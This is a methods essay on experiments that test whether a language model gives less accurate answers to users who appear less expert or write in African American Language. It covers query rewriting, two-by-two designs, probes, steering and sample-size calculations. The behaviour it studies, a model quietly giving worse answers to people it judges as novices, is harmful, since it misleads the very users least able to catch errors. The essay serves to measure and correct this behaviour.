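If answers improve after a rewrite, the original style was probably part of the problem. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tested six medical document search systems on 647 queries in African American Language and on translations of them into mainstream English. Three systems improved, but none closed a gap that had been significant before translation. The remaining gap could reflect content that the translation changed or something it failed to change.

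In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025), one model rewrites a question in dialect into clear standard English, and later checks whether the answer fits what the user meant. This is sensible for a product, where any improvement is welcome, but in an experiment the rewriting would change the question's clarity as well as its dialect.

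#### Rewriting twice

Even a careful rewriter makes unintended changes, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, but the idea also applies to questions. Researchers would rewrite a novice's message in an expert's style, rewrite the result back into a novice's style, and compare the answers to the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so the corrected typos cancel out.

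The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the attribute under study. The first assumption is doubtful here, because a model may insert a more precise term when making a message sound expert and remove one when making it sound lay. Rewriting twice wouldn't cancel that difference, so the check on facts is still necessary.

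### Crossing real and displayed expertise

A two-by-two design separates the effect of people's expertise from the effect of how expert they appear to the model. Novices and experts work on the same questions. For each question, software randomly decides whether the model sees the person's messages in a novice's style or an expert's. Graders then score the model's answers and the participants' final choices.

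Two-by-two designs are common. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* used one to vary whether participants saw opposing arguments and whether they knew about a possible £6 bonus. Neither factor changed how expert participants seemed.

In an invented example with two-choice questions, novices accept 90% of right answers and catch 40% of wrong ones, while experts accept 95% and catch 80%. The experts also ask better questions, so the model's answers to them are more accurate whichever style it sees.

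| Real expertise | Displayed expertise | Accuracy received | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice | 0.70 | 0.750 |
| Novice | Expert | 0.78 | 0.790 |
| Expert | Novice | 0.76 | 0.914 |
| Expert | Expert | 0.84 | 0.926 |

The model gives more accurate answers to people displayed as experts. Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, from 0.70 to 0.78 for actual novices and from 0.76 to 0.84 for actual experts.

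The effect on team accuracy is smaller. Looking like an expert raises accuracy by 4.0 points for novices but only 1.2 for experts, because experts catch most of the additional errors. An experiment that recorded only final choices could easily miss the reaction among experts.

Without the manipulation, researchers would have seen only the first and last rows, a gap of 17.6 points. They can now divide it up, starting from the novices' 0.750:

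1. Looking like experts would raise the novices' score to 0.790, which is 4.0 points.
2. Asking questions as good as the experts' would raise the accuracy received to 0.84 and the score to 0.820, which is another 3.0 points.
3. Judging the answers as well as the experts do would raise the score to 0.926, the remaining 10.6 points.

The 0.820 in the second step comes from applying the novices' acceptance and detection rates to the experts' answers, so it isn't in the table. This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same. Taking the steps in another order would change their sizes.

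The main cost is recruiting experts, who are expensive and have to work on tasks where the model still makes mistakes they can catch. The display can also go wrong in several ways:

- A statement such as "the user is a physician" is easy to add, but a model may react to it differently from the way it reacts to wording. It may also clash with a naive question, and models sometimes answer worse when the asker doesn't seem to fit the question.
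- Making an expert sound like a novice can remove precise terms that the model needed.
- A novice displayed as an expert may get a dense answer and misunderstand it. Their acceptance rate would then fall even if the answer was right.
- The display should change expertise alone. In the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the effect of less schooling was largest for foreign users.

### Showing everyone the same recorded conversations

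Researchers can hold the model's answers constant by recording conversations in advance, showing them to both novices and experts, and asking each person for a final answer. Any difference between the two groups' answers must come from how people judge what they read, because the model can't react to them. To compare two protocols, researchers would train a separate group of novices in each and show both groups the same recordings.

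The second *Confirmation bias* experiment took this approach, partly because the model's changing answers had made the first experiment's results harder to interpret. It didn't compare novices with experts, though. Some participants reported medical or legal experience, but this didn't significantly predict their results. Researchers who want to compare real expertise should probably test participants' knowledge rather than rely on self-reports.

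The choice of recordings determines which controlled direct effect the experiment measures. If all the conversations come from novices, it measures how well people judge answers written for novices. If half come from novices and half from experts, and everyone sees both kinds, the experiment also tests whether errors in answers written for novices are easier to catch than errors in answers written for experts.

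Participants in this design can't question the model because the conversation is already over, so the experiment can't measure the main benefit of a protocol that teaches people to cross-examine a model. Researchers could let participants choose among follow-up questions with prewritten answers, but that would still limit what they could ask.

Errors can also be scarce. In the *Confirmation bias* experiment, the detection rate came from only the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Including more wrong answers would make the estimate more precise, but participants should trust a model less if it is wrong half the time, so their acceptance rate would probably fall.

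### Checking how expert the model thinks the participants are

Researchers can check whether rewriting participants' messages hides their inexperience from the model by giving the rewritten messages to a separate copy of the model and asking it to rate the writer's expertise. They should do this outside the experiment, because asking about expertise during the conversation could change the model's answers.

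The ratings should differ between the displayed novice and expert styles, and should be about the same for novices and experts displayed in the same style. If either condition isn't met, the manipulation has failed. Each message needs several ratings because they can change from one attempt to the next.

This check is easy to run, but a model's description of a user may not reflect what influences its answers. With an open-weight model, researchers can also train a probe on its activations. They then need evidence that the probe detects expertise rather than something correlated with it, such as message length.

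*Don't Ask* (2026) shows one way to test a probe, although it studied models' own states and not their impressions of users. The researchers steered each model's replies in both directions along a probe, and an outside model judged which of two replies was closer to the intended state. The judge chose correctly 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for perceived expertise should pass a similar test, in which a judge picks out the reply meant for an expert.

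### Steering the model's picture of the user

Researchers can use steering to test whether perceived expertise affects accuracy. They steer the model to treat the writer of a given message as more or less expert, then score its answers for correctness. If accuracy rises when the model treats a novice's message as an expert's, facts missing from the message can't explain the rise, because the message is the same.

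In a live experiment, researchers could also steer the model to treat every participant as having the same level of expertise. This would remove its reaction to differences in expertise while leaving participants free to ask what they like.

Fuentes and Mueller, who measured reading level instead of correctness, had to search for a suitable steering strength. They compared reading level with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under a language model. Steering too strongly can make a model write badly, and a researcher could mistake that damage for worse treatment of novices.

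One control is to steer equally hard in an unrelated direction, which shows how much accuracy falls from the disturbance alone. Another is to steer toward expertise on messages that already look expert, where answers should change little. Neither rules out that steering also changes the model's other beliefs about the user, such as their age or intentions.

Outside researchers can't steer the leading commercial models, so this method is better suited to studying how the reaction works in an open-weight model than to correcting the result of an experiment on another model.

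### How many answers are needed?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two conditions. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is the variance of the difference multiplied by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, and divided by δ².

For separate groups of right-or-wrong answers with accuracy near p, that variance is 2p(1 − p). The number of answers per condition is then

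n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/δ²

Reliably detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is near 75% takes 16 × 0.75 × 0.25/0.05², or 1,200 answers per condition. Bowman and colleagues had 400, enough by the same formula to reliably detect a difference of about 8.7 points. That was sufficient for the large gains they reported over unaided participants, but they could easily have missed a 5-point effect of the model's reaction.

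#### Repeated participants

The figure of 1,200 assumes every answer is independent. Answers from the same person are usually somewhat alike, so each additional answer adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person.

Even a correlation of 0.02 matters if each person answers many questions. The requirement rises to about 3,600 answers from 36 people per condition when each person gives 100 answers, compared with about 1,400 answers from 142 people when each gives 10.

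Questions also repeat, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, where the 400 answers in each condition covered only 100 questions. In the second *Confirmation bias* experiment, results varied much more between questions than between participants (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale), so researchers need many different questions as well as many people.

The analysis has to account for variation between participants and between questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Confirmation bias* used statistical models with separate terms for participants and questions, but in the first experiment, where each person answered four questions, some of these models failed to produce a usable fit. A simulation before recruitment can reveal such problems. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language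 models, can simulate the statistical power of a comparison in which the same hard questions cause errors in both conditions.

#### Measuring the reaction directly

Final scores are an inefficient way to detect the model's reaction. In the two-by-two example, making novices look like experts to the model raised their team accuracy by 4 points, which would take about 1,700 answers in each of the two novice cells to detect. It raised the accuracy of what they received from the model by 8 points, which would take only about 470 answers per cell. Testing whether the effect on team accuracy differs between novices (4.0 points) and experts (1.2 points) would take about 5,000 answers in each of the four cells.

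An even better design is to collect messages once and send each to the model in both styles, so that researchers can compare replies to the same message. Additional replies are also easy to collect, and they make smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten replies per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

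### What every experiment should report

A full two-by-two design will often be too expensive. An experiment with live conversations should at least report:

- the accuracy of the model's first and last answers to participants, with refusals and unclear replies counted separately;
- participants' acceptance and detection rates in each condition, calculated from the answers they received and not from the baseline;
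- the model's accuracy on the same questions in free text, and on participants' own first messages, with several replies to each;
- what the system prompt told the model about participants, and how closely their messages copied the written questions;
- a separate copy of the model's ratings of participants' expertise, by condition;
- the numbers of people and questions, with standard errors that allow for repeated use of both.

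Researchers who can add one more test should rewrite participants' first messages in an expert's style, check that the facts are unchanged, and send the rewritten messages to the model. This test requires no new participants.
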